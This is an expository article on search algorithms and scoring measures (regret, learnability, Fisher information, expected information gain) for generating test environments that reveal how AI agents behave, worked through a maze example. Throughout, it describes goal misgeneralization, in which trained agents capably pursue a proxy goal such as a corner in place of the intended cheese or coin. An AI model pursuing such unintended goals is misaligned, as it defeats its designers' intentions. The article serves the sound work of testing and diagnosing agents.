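# Search algorithms for generating informative test environments for AI agents

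## What test environments are and why they are searched for

A test environment is an artificial world in which people run an AI agent to learn how it behaves. It may be a maze, a traffic simulator, or a computer account with files and tools. It responds to the agent's actions over several steps, and it includes a task and a rule for scoring the outcome. Testers can build environments by hand. They can also write a search algorithm that generates or selects large numbers of them, in the hope of finding the few that would settle a question about the agent.

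The agent under test is called the target agent. Testers normally keep it unchanged throughout testing, so that the first test's results still apply to it at the end.

### A mouse in a maze

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The maze is a 15-by-15 grid, and the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.

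The mouse's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available move in every situation. The policy changes during training and stays fixed during testing. A run is one execution of the agent from start to finish. Two runs in the same maze may end differently because both the policy and the world can involve chance.

The description "a mouse looks for cheese in a maze" doesn't specify, among other things, where the walls are, where the mouse starts or where the cheese is. A level is one fully specified environment, with all such details fixed. A generator is a program that produces levels from chosen parameters or a random seed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting square of one maze fixed and moved only the cheese, which gave them 122 levels to run. If the walls can vary too, 225 squares that can each be wall or open floor allow 2^225 patterns,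 about 5 × 10^67. Most of those would make poor mazes, but there would still be too many good ones to run them all.

Suppose the cheese is in the bottom-right corner and the mouse fails to reach it. Perhaps the mouse cannot find its way through mazes. Or perhaps it navigates well but went straight to the top-left corner, because during training "go to the corner" earned almost the same reward as "go to the cheese". The first explanation concerns competence, which is what an agent can do when it tries, and the second concerns disposition, which is what an agent tends to do or pursue when it has several options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a related distinction that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018 between benign failures, where an agent is incapable in a new situation, and malign failures, where it capably pursues something its designers did not intend. The distinction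 affects how to fix the failure. More navigation practice would help a mouse that gets lost, but it would only make a corner-seeking mouse reach the corner faster.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper-right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent kept going to that corner. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates a similar result in CoinRun, a simple platform game, where the agent runs capably to the end of the level and typically ignores the coin it was supposed to collect.

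A hypothesis is a candidate account of the agent, and it assigns probabilities to the agent's behaviour in each level. The table shows roughly what three hypotheses about the mouse predict in four levels.

| Level | The mouse cannot navigate | It navigates well and pursues cheese | It navigates well and pursues the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top-left corner | Wanders, usually gets no cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
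| Cheese on the only path to the top-left corner | Wanders, usually gets no cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese on its way |
| Cheese in the bottom-right corner | Wanders, usually gets no cheese | Gets the cheese | Goes to the top-left corner, gets no cheese |
| Cheese sealed behind walls | Gets no cheese | Gets no cheese | Goes to the top-left corner, gets no cheese |

Only the third level has everything a tester would want. It is a distinguishing level, meaning that a mouse pursuing a proxy goal (the corner) behaves differently from one pursuing the intended goal (the cheese). The second level is not distinguishing, because although the cheese is no longer in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse still collects it.

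Even in the third level, the tester has to record more than whether the mouse reaches the cheese, because the lost mouse and the corner-seeking mouse both score zero on that measure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also scored their mice as if the corner had been the goal. If a mouse does well when the cheese is in the corner, and then scores high on the corner and low on the cheese when the two are apart, it can evidently navigate.

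### The loop that the methods share

Most search algorithms for test environments go through the same five steps and repeat them until the budget of runs, hours or money is gone:

1. Propose a level.
2. Check that the level is valid.
3. Run the target agent in it, once or several times.
4. Score the result.
5. Choose where to look for the next level.

The second step is easy to neglect. Even a perfect mouse will fail in a maze where the cheese is walled in, and a careless tester would blame the mouse. Some of the levels Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to evaluate their mice had no solution, so they treated the score of mice trained only on levels with the cheese away from the corner as the practical maximum.

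Five families of algorithms run this loop, and they differ in which step they change. Procedural generation changes the proposal step. A programmer writes a generator that produces levels, often at random, and in the basic version the outcome of one run doesn't influence the next proposal.

Monte Carlo tree search and quality-diversity search both change the fifth step. Monte Carlo tree search builds a level through a sequence of small decisions, such as where to put a wall or the cheese. It uses most of its runs on sequences that have scored well so far, but still tests some it has rarely tried. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of the best level of each type and makes new levels by altering the stored ones.

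Unsupervised environment design changes the third and fourth steps. The agent keeps learning between runs, and a common score is regret, which is the best return (total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less) that any policy could achieve in the level minus the return the agent achieved there. In Bayesian experimental design, most of the work happens before the run. The method starts from explicit hypotheses and picks the level with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about those hypotheses, measured in bits.

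In practice the families overlap. For instance, the environment-design methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried take their first levels from an ordinary procedural generator.

### Levels that teach nothing

Testers search for levels because a great many produce the same behaviour from every agent, and running those is a waste. If every level were about equally informative, searching would have little advantage over drawing levels at random and running as many as the budget allowed.

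In *Measuring universal intelligence*, an early treatment of this problem, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) sought an "anytime" test that would work on any agent, whether human, animal or machine. An examiner could stop the test at any moment and still get an estimate, which would improve the longer the test ran. The two researchers started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent's intelligence as its performance summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2^−K.

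This weighting is a poor way to sample test environments. An environment with a one-bit program would be drawn half of the time, and the sixteen or so simplest environments would make up about 95% of the draws. Many of the environments are also useless as tests. One may always return the same observation and reward, whatever the agent does, and another may give rewards at random. Almost any two agents would look alike in either, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe said that such environments lack "discriminative power".

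As a remedy, they accepted only environments that are "n-actions reward-sensitive". A deterministic environment has this property if, after any sequence of actions, the agent still has two continuations of equal length, at most n actions long, that bring different total rewards. The agent may enter a region it can never leave, but its choices there must still affect its rewards. Draughts fails this condition because in some positions a player will lose whatever the next move is. Scoring a late defeat above an early one would fix this. They also required environments to be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero.

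The test they built on this filter recognisably follows the five-step loop. It begins with environments of the lowest complexity and allows a microsecond for each. In every round the algorithm draws a balanced, reward-sensitive environment of about the current complexity that the agent has not yet seen, runs the agent in it until time is up, and adds the average reward to a running total. It then multiplies the complexity by one plus half the reward, so that a perfect score raises it by 50% and the worst possible score halves it. The time allowance grows by half each round, whatever the reward. The examiner can stop at any time and take the average reward over the environments used as the estimate.

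Insa Cabrera (2010), in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, soon built prototype software to generate such environments, and noted that a randomly generated environment is not necessarily useful for measuring intelligence. Each environment is a set of cells joined by the agent's possible moves. Two objects, Good and Evil, move through the cells by the same rule, with Good leaving positive rewards behind it and Evil leaving negative ones. The generator chooses the cells and connections at random, then checks that every cell can be reached from every other. The argument that the environments are reward-sensitive depends on this check, because an agent confined to one part of the space might never get near Good or Evil.

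Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), then tested agents of known design in these environments. In one example with eight cells and 10,000 interactions, an agent moving at random averaged about 0. An agent that followed Good whenever Good was within reach averaged about 0.5, and one that could see the next moves of Good and Evil in advance averaged about 0.83. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience, kept learning throughout the test and reached about 0.625. The environment therefore separated the four agents, but Q-learning improved slowly and overtook the simple follower only late in the test. A test that stopped before then would have ranked those two in the opposite order. Across 300 generated environments, Q-learning's score fell as the environments became more complex,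 while the other three agents' scores hardly changed. That pattern is more informative about how Q-learning works than any single average. The experimenter set the properties of each environment, such as the number of cells, in advance, and the prototype did not yet adapt to the agent.

Reward sensitivity guarantees only that some two courses of action would earn different rewards. The hypotheses under discussion may still predict the same course of action. For example, if a fresh piece of cheese appears in the top-left corner of the maze whenever the mouse eats one, the maze passes the filter for a large enough n. This maze can distinguish a capable mouse from a lost one, but not a mouse that pursues cheese from one that pursues the corner.

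A related difficulty is that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe read low reward as low intelligence. They use rewards to direct the examinee towards the task, much as an experimenter uses food with an ape. A mouse that always went to the corner would do poorly whenever the cheese was elsewhere, and the algorithm would then give it easier mazes.

### Three purposes

What counts as a good level depends on what the tester is trying to do, and the literature tends to run three aims together.

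Searching for levels in which the agent does badly is sensible before releasing a system, when one serious failure may be reason enough to hold it back. But such a search can return the same kind of failure many times. A corner-seeking mouse will miss the cheese in most of the 122 levels that differ only in where the cheese is. A search that returned a hundred of these failures would still have found only one failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause.

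Someone training an agent wants levels it can still learn from. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an adversary (the part of the training program that selects levels) searches for levels with high regret. While the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary tends to favour levels with the cheese away from the corner, provided such levels come up and the program estimates regret well. Training on those levels then changes the mouse's policy. That is the purpose of training, but it makes the results harder to use as evidence, because a low score from early in the process describes a policy that no longer exists.

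Telling hypotheses apart requires levels on which they predict different behavior, and a success on such a level can be as informative as a failure. If the mouse fetches the cheese from the bottom-right corner, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis that it only goes to the top left. A search for failures would discard the same run.

One level can serve all three aims, as the maze with its cheese in the bottom-right corner does for a corner-seeking mouse. But regret, one of the scores that drive the search, measures only how much better the mouse could have done, not why it fell short. Regret is just as high when a skilled mouse heads for the wrong corner as when a clumsy mouse gets lost in a long, winding maze. To tell the two apart, the tester could put the cheese back in the top-left corner of an equally hard maze and test the mouse again.

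## Measuring how much a test would reveal

A search algorithm looks for levels that maximise some measure, and improving the algorithm won't help if the measure is unsuitable. Researchers have used at least five measures: failure probability, regret, success variance, Fisher information and expected information gain. Each suits a different purpose, and the level that scores highest on one may score poorly on another.

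Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a mouse seeks cheese or that it seeks the top-left corner. In Maze A the cheese is in that corner, and either kind of mouse gets it with probability 0.95. In Maze B the cheese is somewhere else, and a cheese-seeking mouse gets it with probability 0.9, a corner-seeking mouse with probability 0.1. In Maze C the cheese is behind a wall and no mouse gets it. Getting the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the tester records only whether the mouse got it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a perfect mouse would always get the cheese in Mazes A and B, and that later rewards are not discounted.

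### Failure probability and regret

The simplest score is the chance that the agent fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define it for each starting condition x as

f(x) = P(failure | x),

where the probability covers all the randomness in the agent and its world. They were looking for catastrophic failures, such as a simulated car hitting a wall. A tester who knew f and wanted to see a failure as soon as possible, they point out, should find the x with the highest f and run the agent there repeatedly until it fails.

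For the mouse, f is 0.05 in Maze A and 1 in Maze C under either hypothesis. In Maze B it is 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which hypothesis is true. A search for failures therefore picks Maze C, where the mouse fails on the first run and the tester learns nothing about it. This problem hardly arose for Uesato and colleagues, because their agents could handle nearly all starting conditions. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

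It does arise when an algorithm can build whatever level it likes. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe how an adversary that minimises the agent's reward tends to produce mazes with unreachable goals. They proposed that the adversary maximise regret instead:

regret(π, x) = U(π*, x) − U(π, x).

Here U(π, x) is the expected return of the agent's policy π in level x, and π* is the best policy for that level. In Maze C, the best policy also gets a return of 0, so regret is 0. Regret is 0.05 in Maze A and either 0.1 or 0.9 in Maze B.

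In a solvable level with these simple rewards, regret equals the failure probability, so the two scores differ only on levels that the best policy cannot reliably solve. This difference mattered in *No Regrets*, where Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot on the levels with the highest failure rates. The method worked well when they sampled only solvable levels, but poorly when they sampled from all levels, because the unsolvable ones had the highest failure rates.

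High regret does not guarantee that a level is informative, though. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm, so an agent that guesses averages 0. The best policy for either maze alone goes straight to the correct arm and earns 1, so regret is 1 even though no agent could average more than 0 across the pair. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing these two mazes over ordinary ones, where regret is at most 0.9 but the agent could still improve. A tester would also learn little from the T-shaped mazes, since a brilliant agent and a mediocre one would both have to guess.

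### Success variance

People who train agents often want levels that the agent solves some of the time. Rutherford and colleagues score each level by

p(1 − p),

which they call learnability. It is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. One justification is that p is the chance of a successful run to learn from, while 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) accordingly writes it as the variance of returns, and Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of rewards where outcomes aren't simply pass or fail.

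*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) gives a more mechanical reason, from the training of language models. Some common training algorithms compare the reward for each attempt at a question with the average reward for that question. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the question has no effect on the model.

A tester can't use the success variance in Maze B to tell which hypothesis is true, because it is 0.09 under either one (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 are equal). This is so even though the variances of 0.0475 in Maze A, 0.09 in Maze B and 0 in Maze C seem to put the mazes in the right order.

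Maze D has a hidden mechanism that flips a coin at the start of each run. On heads it drops the cheese at the mouse's feet, and on tails it takes the cheese away. Every mouse succeeds half the time, whatever it wants and however well it navigates. The success variance is 0.25, the highest possible and nearly three times that of Maze B, even though the mouse has no effect on the result. Regret is 0 because no policy can raise the success rate.

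Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic worlds with pass-or-fail outcomes. In such a world, variation between runs of the same level comes from the agent's own choices, which training can change. Many test environments for AI agents don't meet that condition because websites time out, simulated users vary their answers between runs, and graders make mistakes.

### Fisher information

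The same expression, p(1 − p), has a firmer connection with measurement in item response theory, the statistical theory behind many educational tests. A common version models the chance that a test-taker of ability θ gets an item right as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance is one half. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. Fisher information measures how precisely an outcome pins down θ. For an item with two outcomes, it is the squared slope of p divided by the variance of the outcome:

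I(θ) = (dp/dθ)² / (p(1 − p)).

The slope of this particular curve is a·p(1 − p), and substituting it gives

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p).

The variance starts in the denominator, as noise that makes the outcome harder to interpret. It ends up in the numerator only because the model's curve is steepest where the outcome is most uncertain. In the one-parameter version, the Rasch model, every item has a = 1, so the information is p(1 − p). *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used this version to choose test questions for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Under the Rasch model's assumptions, the most learnable level for an agent also reveals the most about the agent's ability.

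Maze D has a flat curve, with p = 0.5 at every ability, so a = 0 and the information is 0. Smaller differences in discrimination also matter, because information depends on the square of discrimination. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. One item in that work has a discrimination of 1.53, so it provides a maximum of about 0.59 (1.53² / 4), compared with 0.25 for a Rasch item.

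Real benchmarks contain items that come close to Maze D. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Sets of 100 questions chosen by Fisher information from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in sets chosen at random.

She and Lin's results suggest that the Rasch assumptions can make estimates less accurate. When they ran 100 of their benchmark's 519 questions, chosen by Rasch information, their estimate of the agent's overall pass rate was off by 2.92 percentage points on average, about the same as with random choice (2.94). A model with several kinds of ability and a separate discrimination for each question reduced the error to 1.97 points.

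*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that Fisher information is also local. It depends on the true θ, which the tester doesn't know, so in practice the tester plugs in an estimate. A Rasch item with difficulty 0 provides information of 0.25 if the agent's ability is 0, but only about 0.045 if it is 3. Choosing items one by one for their information can also produce a lopsided test. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that this tends to select very hard tasks that resemble one another, and instead divides the test budget among bands of difficulty.

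The question about the mouse's goal poses a more basic obstacle, because Fisher information requires a continuous scale and there is none between "seeks cheese" and "seeks the corner".

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain works for separate hypotheses as well as for continuous scales. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p, the entropy is

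h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has 0. In the usual definition, which Rainforth and colleagues also give, the expected information gain of a level is the entropy of the hypotheses before the run, minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(x) = H(hypothesis) − average H(hypothesis | outcome).

With two equally likely hypotheses, the tester starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the mouse gets the cheese in Maze B, the probability that it seeks cheese rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability that it seeks the corner rises to 0.9. Either way, h(0.9) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. In Mazes A and C, every outcome is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the tester's probabilities stay at 0.5 and the gain is 0. A second run in Maze B would add only about 0.21 bits, because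 its information would partly overlap with that from the first.

The gain is the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, which is symmetric. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used that symmetry to rewrite it in terms of outcomes:

EIG(x) = H(outcome) − average H(outcome | hypothesis).

The first term is the tester's total uncertainty about what will happen. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the right hypothesis. For Maze B the terms are 1 and 0.469, so the gain is again 0.531. For Maze D they are both 1, so the gain is 0, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin flip even for someone who knows the right hypothesis. Houlsby and colleagues note that methods which use only the first term can do badly in classification because they repeatedly ask about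 the noisiest cases.

Variance splits in the same way, which explains why p(1 − p) is a doubtful guide for testers. Before running Maze B, the tester gives the mouse an even chance, so the prediction has a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from the disagreement between the hypotheses and 0.09 from the randomness that each of them predicts. If the tester estimates p(1 − p) by running the mouse many times in Maze B, the result will be 0.09, which reflects only the randomness.

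| Score | Maze A: cheese in the corner | Maze B: cheese elsewhere | Maze C: cheese behind a wall | Maze D: coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.05 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regret | 0.05 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Success variance | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by regret also puts Maze B first among these four, but a long, winding maze in which either kind of mouse gets lost half the time could rank higher. Regret in that maze is 0.5, compared with 0.1 in Maze B for a mouse that seeks cheese.

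Maze B is also a distinguishing level under the formal definition by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, because at least one policy that is optimal for reaching the corner falls short of the best return for cheese. Their definition covers only optimal policies, so a maze can meet it even if real mice are too clumsy for the difference to show up in their results. In that case, the expected information gain would be close to 0.

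When θ is a continuous ability that the tester already knows fairly well, expected information gain is nearly proportional to Fisher information. The gain is roughly the Fisher information times half the variance of the tester's beliefs about θ (divided by ln 2 to convert to bits). The two measures diverge when the tester is very unsure of θ, which is usually the case early in testing.

The gain also depends on the tester's prior beliefs. If the tester is already 99% sure that the mouse seeks cheese, the gain from a run in Maze B is only about 0.025 bits.

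How much a test would reveal also depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose the tester is also unsure of the mouse's skill, and thinks it equally likely that the mouse succeeds in Maze A 95% of the time or 50% of the time, whatever its goal. A run in Maze A then gives about 0.2 bits of information about the mouse's skill and still none about its goal. Houlsby and colleagues show how to average out the quantities the tester doesn't care about before computing the entropies. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the total into information about which kind of model is right and information about that model's parameters. In simulated science problems, maximising the sum gave better results than maximising either part. A tester who only wants to know the mouse's goal would have reason to use the first part alone.

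### What each score needs

| Score | What the tester must supply |
|---|---|
| Failure probability | A checker that recognises failures, and another that rejects unsolvable levels |
| Regret | The best achievable return, from an optimal policy or a reference agent |
| Success variance | Repeated runs of the target agent in each level |
| Fisher information | An item model, usually fitted to the results of many other agents |
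| Expected information gain | Explicit hypotheses, their prior probabilities, and the outcomes each one predicts |

Failures can be too rare to estimate f directly, so Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. Using this predictor, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find one in which the humanoid fell. The approach assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations as the earlier versions.

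Regret is measured against an optimal policy, which is seldom available outside small problems. Dennis and colleagues replace the optimal policy with a second agent trained alongside the first, while other methods estimate regret from the agent's own record. Rutherford and colleagues found that two popular estimates of this kind correlated more closely with the agent's success rate than with regret, and so favoured levels the agent had already mastered.

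Measuring success variance requires no second agent and no theory, but the agent must attempt each level several times. With only a few runs, the obvious estimate is too low on average. Suppose an agent solves a level half the time and the tester runs it twice. Half of such pairs have one success and one failure, which gives an estimate of 0.25, and the rest give 0. The average is 0.125, half the true value. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* includes the standard correction, which multiplies the estimate by K/(K − 1) for K runs and here raises the average to 0.25. The total number of runs can be large because most levels are not worth keeping. By default, Rutherford and colleagues try 5,000 random levels to collect 1,000 good ones.

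An item model has to be fitted to past test results. Hofmann and colleagues used results from 102 language models, and She and Lin used 287 earlier runs of their own agent. The item model goes out of date as agents improve, because it gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the original language models could answer, and so cannot rank those questions for a stronger agent. Testers also cannot report the raw pass rate on the chosen questions as the agent's score. She and Lin explain that questions chosen for being informative are not representative, so the overall pass rate has to come from the fitted item model.

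Expected information gain is the only one of the five measures that a tester can compute for a new level without running the target agent or an item model, but it requires the most thought beforehand, because someone has to write down the hypotheses and work out what each predicts. Rainforth and colleagues point out that a simulator is enough if it can draw a hypothesis at random and then produce an outcome. For the mouse, a tester could train some mice known to seek cheese and others known to seek the corner, and use their success rates in each maze as the predictions.

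None of these scores accounts for how long a run lasts. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) adds a term for costs or preferences to the expected information gain in its experiments. Among other things, this lets the experimenters phase out tests that take participants too long.

### When the true account is missing

Expected information gain measures how much a test is expected to reduce uncertainty among the hypotheses the tester has listed. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the tester can move quickly towards a false conclusion.

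Suppose the mouse cannot navigate, and finds the cheese on 10% of its runs in both Maze A and Maze B. The tester, who has considered only cheese-seeking and corner-seeking, starts with Maze B. Each failure there is nine times as likely from a corner-seeking mouse as from a cheese-seeking one. After five failures in a row, which this mouse will produce more often than not, the tester's odds that it seeks the corner are 59,049 to 1. A few runs in Maze A would expose the mistake, because three failures in a row there have a probability of about 1 in 8,000 under either hypothesis. But the expected information gain of Maze A is 0, so a search that maximises expected information gain would not choose it over Maze B.

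Rainforth and colleagues warn of the same problem. The method represents uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, but not the possibility that all of them are wrong, and it can get stuck on a series of similar tests that yield poor data. In their extreme example, which is fitting a straight line, the expected information gain is always highest at the two ends of the range, so the experimenter never measures the middle, where a curve would show.

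In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) respond by planning for the worst case. They assume reality may differ from the tester's model by up to a set amount, in whichever way would make the test least useful. The resulting rule gives each observation less weight by raising its likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the tester's odds after five failures would be 243 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, which is less overconfident but still favors the wrong hypothesis. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) takes a related approach and reports results about as good as the standard method's when the model is right, and usually better when it is wrong.

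Another option is to deliberately look for errors in the model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes separate scores for how efficiently an experiment uses data, how well its results hold up when the model is somewhat wrong, and how well it would detect that the model is wrong.

Yuh and colleagues try to supply the missing hypothesis by having a language model propose candidate equations for an unknown system. A numerical program fits the equations to the data and calculates how well the data support each one. It then chooses the next experiment by expected information gain and reports where the current candidates predict badly, so that the language model can suggest new ones. On four sets of simulated science problems, this method had a lower final prediction error than any of the methods they compared it with. The resulting probabilities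 still apply only within the current pool of candidates, and more data cannot by itself add a candidate to the pool.

Even this loop would have difficulty identifying the lost mouse if all the data came from Maze B. The corner-seeking hypothesis predicts that a mouse will fail there on 90% of its runs, as the lost mouse does, so there would be no misfit to prompt a new hypothesis. It would help to record where the mouse went, or to set aside a few runs for levels like Maze A, where all the hypotheses make the same prediction and a surprising result would count against all of them.

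## Procedural generation and random sampling

The simplest way to test an agent with a procedural generator is to draw levels at random, run the agent in each and average the scores. A cleverer search is worth using only if it beats this baseline. Most searches also depend on a generator, because they look for good levels among those it can produce.

### How a generator builds a level

A generator takes parameters, such as the size of a maze, and a seed, the number that starts its sequence of random choices. The same parameters and seed always produce the same level, so a tester can store a level as a few numbers, rebuild it later and run two agents in identical copies.

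Construction rules turn these inputs into a layout. For example, Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, includes a maze game. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this game uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells. It goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall only if no path yet joins the cells on either side. On a 7-by-7 grid, it removes 48 of the 84 inner walls, which leaves a path between every pair of cells.

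The generator also has to ensure that each level has a solution. Mazes built with Kruskal's algorithm need no separate check, because the mouse can always reach the cheese. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (2026) likewise builds a solution of an exact length into each workshop task, ensures that no shorter one works, and then adds recipes that look promising but mislead the agent.

Other generators create a candidate environment first and then check it. *ArgGYM* (2026), which generates puzzles about conflicting arguments, checks that each candidate contains the kind of reasoning it is meant to test. A symbolic program then works out which arguments can be accepted, and the generator rejects any candidate that fails either step. Rejection can skew the sample. For example, if a generator places walls at random and discards mazes with no route to the goal, it discards more crowded mazes than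 open ones, so the remaining mazes have fewer walls on average than the generator's settings specify.

Next, the program has to present the level to the agent. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) describes 37 grid-world tasks that present every situation in five forms, including a picture, a text map and a description in words. Language models consistently did better with the text map than with the description. The form of presentation can also change which agent scores higher. On the generated business-software tasks in *Anchor* (2026), GPT-5.5 beat Claude when the agents worked through code but lost to it when they used a graphical interface.

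Finally, the level needs a scoring rule. Berseth compares the agent's return with those of a random agent and a hand-written solver:

score = (agent − random) / (solver − random).

If the random agent earns 2, the solver 10 and the target agent 6, the score is 0.5. Subtracting the score from 1 gives the agent's regret relative to the solver, scaled so that the random agent's regret is 1. Some solvers are slightly suboptimal, so an agent can score above 1.

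The same steps work for agents that use software tools. *AgentLTL* (2026) starts from a template, a seed and a difficulty setting, and fills numbers into a written procedure. The generator carries out the procedure to get the right answer and the right sequence of tool calls, then turns that sequence into rules for checking the agent's calls. The scoring limits the penalty for a single early arithmetic error, which helps testers distinguish an agent that calculates badly from one that skips steps.

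A search can find only the levels that its generator can produce. For example, Kruskal's algorithm leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so none of its mazes can show whether a mouse prefers the shorter of two routes. Testing that would require construction rules that allow more than one route.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose that a fraction p of a generator's levels would reveal something the tester wants to know. The chance that n random levels all miss this region is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs

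n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If one level in 1,000 falls in the region, a random sample must contain 2,995 levels to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 1,000 has only a 63% chance.

| Share of levels in the region | Random levels needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 110,000 | about 330,000 |

The last row matches the failure rate of the simulated humanoid, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues, who tested it, warn that ordinary random testing can miss failures. The tester also needs more levels if the agent doesn't fail every time. If it fails on half of its runs in a region that holds one level in 1,000, the tester needs 5,990 levels, at one run each, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

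How long a few thousand runs take depends on the agent. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. A language-model agent that spends ten minutes on each task would need about three weeks to complete 2,995 tasks one after another.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when testing finds no failures. An agent with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of completing n runs without a failure, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000 such runs, that it is below about 0.1%.

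A major strength of random sampling is that its bound on the agent's failure rate holds regardless of how many levels the generator can produce or how the agent works, provided that the runs are independent and the levels come from the distribution the tester cares about. A directed search that finds a failure shows only that the failure is possible, unless the tester weights the results to correct for how the search chose its levels.

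But the bound applies only to the average failure rate over all levels. A rate of 0.1% could mean that the agent fails once in 1,000 runs on any level, or that it fails every time on one level in 1,000. Rerunning the agent on the levels where it failed would usually show which is the case.

Some generated levels may also be unsolvable. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they don't guarantee it. If 99% were solvable, a perfect agent would still fail about 10 out of every 1,000 levels.

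When a tester is comparing hypotheses, the value of a random run depends on how common informative levels are. A run in Maze B was worth 0.531 bits to a tester who wanted to know whether a mouse seeks the cheese or the corner. If one level in 1,000 is like Maze B and the rest reveal nothing, a random run is worth about 0.0005 bits on average. If half are like Maze B, the average is about 0.27 bits, and choosing levels carefully would only double it. A tester who has written down what each hypothesis predicts can also draw thousands of random levels, calculate the expected gain for each, and run the agent only in the best few.

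Informative levels are often rare because several conditions have to be met at once. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key, treat the door as another wall and walk to the goal. Only a very small subset require the key. Useful levels get harder to find by chance as the mazes grow, and training methods that relied on random levels failed in the larger ones.

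### What Procgen's new levels revealed

Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen to find out whether agents learn a skill or memorise particular levels. Many researchers at the time trained and tested agents on the same Atari games, where an agent repeatedly meets nearly identical situations. An agent that had memorised the right moves could score as well in these games as one that had learned to play, but it would do badly on a new level.

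Researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on other levels from the same generator. With small training sets, agents did much better on the levels they had seen than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, enlarging the training set past a certain point also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers attributed this to the mix of levels acting as a natural curriculum.

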